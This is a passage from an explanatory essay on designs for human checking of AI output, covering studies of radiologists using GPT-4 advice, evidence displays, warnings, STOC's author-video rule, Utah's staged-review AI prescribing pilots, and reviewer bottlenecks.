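| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they adopted a wrong diagnosis |
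|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% for the first |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct GPT-4's errors. But GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so part of the gain may come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for whether the advice was right. It had no significant advantage when the analysis was limited to cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, but this excluded many cases in which the format could have made a difference. Radiologists who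 saw the reasoning also adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only an answer.

The list of five did worst at preventing over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of options looks complete, so the reader stops looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it. This explanation is plausible, but GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so a few unusual cases could have changed these rates considerably.

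Showing people the evidence might work better than explaining the AI's answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. The verdicts came from a small open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and half of them were wrong. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window.

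Participants relied on 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones. Explanations made no clear difference to either figure, but participants were more likely to open all the evidence without one (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations). People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less.

Warren and colleagues argue that access to evidence helped people judge the AI's verdicts, but every group had access, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Still, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with only 10% to 28% in earlier studies where people had to follow links to outside pages. If the hospital's tool had shown the table from the original report beside the sentence about missed appointments, the first planner might have seen the 21% without looking for it.

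Warning people takes less effort than either approach. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments in which people classified images of tissue for an invented disease, with help from an AI that was systematically wrong about some of them. Participants followed the AI's errors less often when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made participants less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later classified 25 more images without the AI's help.

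But in the third experiment, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI. Most people could do the task well alone, and the AI's mistakes were easy to see. In such a case, removing the AI is better than adding a warning. Where the AI is more accurate than its users, a warning may lead them to reject more right answers, as the Estonian students did after reading about ChatGPT's failings.

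Bo and colleagues found this trade-off with three other designs. They added a disclaimer to GPT-4o's advice, highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high, or replaced the answer with guidance that left people to work out the answer themselves. The designs generally made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the AI, and only on the logic questions. The guidance helped people stick to their own correct answers, but took them significantly longer to work through.

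A tool can also split a task into parts and ask people only about the parts where the AI is unsure. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each question into about nine parts, send roughly a fifth of them to people, and combine the answers. On the questions where the AI was least confident, this improved on people's unaided accuracy by 10 percentage points for fact-checking and 25 for long documents. It did not help with detecting deception, because the parts covered the topic of a conversation (gardening advice, for example) and not whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 42 points.

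The 25-point gain is weak evidence about human checking, because people received only 0.5% of the parts for those long documents. Most of the gain probably came from the AI's own answers. The paper also contradicts itself about whether people saw the AI's proposed answers before giving their own. They did according to its description of the method, but not according to its discussion of the results. Not seeing them would have kept people's judgement independent. When the researchers instead showed people the AI's two most likely answers, accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right but by only 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

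### Asking people to explain their work

All these designs help someone check an AI's output. An organisation can also ask the person who submits the work to show that they understand it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying this for its 2027 meeting. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own papers.

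Each submission therefore needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare their slides, but require an author to give the talk and appear on screen. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

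In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Lance Fortnow expects the rule to confirm that at least one author understands the paper, and to discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts. He also worries that it will hurt non-native English speakers. An employer who asked staff to present their AI-assisted work would face the same problem, since fluent speakers can sound as if they understand more than they do.

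Explaining a result is also different from checking it. An author can give a clear talk about a proof that contains a subtle mistake. Much of the reviewers' burden begins with the people who submit work, and the rule mainly puts the effort of understanding that work back on them. A smaller version of the rule might be enough in an office. If the planner had been required to say which table his 12% came from, he would have had to open the report.

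Reviewers are still under pressure despite the videos. The public list for STOC 2027 shows 1,665 papers, up from about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, even though the conference now limits each author to five. Watching every video once would take between 555 and 833 hours, or about six to eight hours each if the committee's 99 members split them evenly. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so it is too early to say whether the rule has improved the papers or the reviews.

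### Loosening review in stages

In a Utah pilot, physicians check an AI system less as it builds up a record. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system, from Nolla Health, can prescribe only pre-approved topical acne treatments and does not handle severe acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week. The pilot runs until October 2027.

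This puts the most checking where people know least about the system, and starting with low-risk drugs limits the harm from a mistake. But rare errors are easy to miss in a small number of patients. If the system made a serious mistake for one patient in 200, the chance of seeing none would be 61% among the first 100 patients (0.995¹⁰⁰) and 8% among the first 500.

In a related pilot, review is loosened only if the AI system agrees with physicians often enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion's system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99% before they move to reviewing monthly samples.

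Such a threshold works only if the reviewers are good at catching errors. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases and physicians never reject a right decision. Reviewers who catch 80% of its errors would disagree with it in 4% of cases, so agreement would be 96% and the system would fail. If they caught only 20%, agreement would be 99%, and the system would pass and be checked even less because its reviewers had missed most of its errors. To avoid this, Utah could have physicians decide some cases before seeing the AI's decision, or plant a few errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

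In Utah's oldest prescribing pilot, a system from Doctronic renews about 190 common medications. The pilot shows how a second reviewer can affect an agreement rate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. When a physician asked for more information instead of approving a renewal, a second physician reviewed that request and usually disagreed with it. In 97% of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

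The second physician looked only at cases where the first had hesitated, so this check can correct false alarms but can't catch errors that the first physician approved. A second reading of some approved renewals would reveal more about safety. The state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Utah's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, called in April 2026 for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state kept the pilot going and set up a joint working group with the board.

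### Bottlenecks and lost skill

The main objection to sending work to a few strong checkers is that they become a bottleneck. Delays grow faster than the workload. Suppose that a reviewer can finish 20 reports a day on average, and that reports arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to approval, in working days, is

1 / (20 − reports arriving per day).

Approval takes a quarter of a day when 16 reports arrive daily, and a full day when 19 do. If more than 20 arrive each day, the queue keeps growing until people skip the review or the reviewer skims. The software company where the load per reviewer doubled ended up with far fewer human reviews and comments.

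An organisation can avoid some of this by sending reviewers only what needs their knowledge. Software or a junior colleague can first check whether citations exist and figures match their sources. The organisation can also limit how much people submit, as STOC does, or leave reviewers some spare capacity. In the example, a reviewer who is idle a fifth of the time approves reports four times as fast as one who is idle a twentieth of the time, though the spare capacity looks wasteful on a quiet day.

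Staff who pass everything to an expert also get little practice in finding errors, and the office will eventually need someone to replace that expert. No long-term study of central review has measured this effect, but the developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial seem to have learned more about debugging when they worked without AI.

Pairing a weaker checker with a stronger one could help the weaker one learn if she reads first, records what she would change, and then sees what her colleague found. Reading first makes her judge each output herself, and the comparison gives her feedback. The pairing would then be useful even if she never catches an error that her colleague misses. But if real errors are rare, the office would have to plant some for her to learn much.
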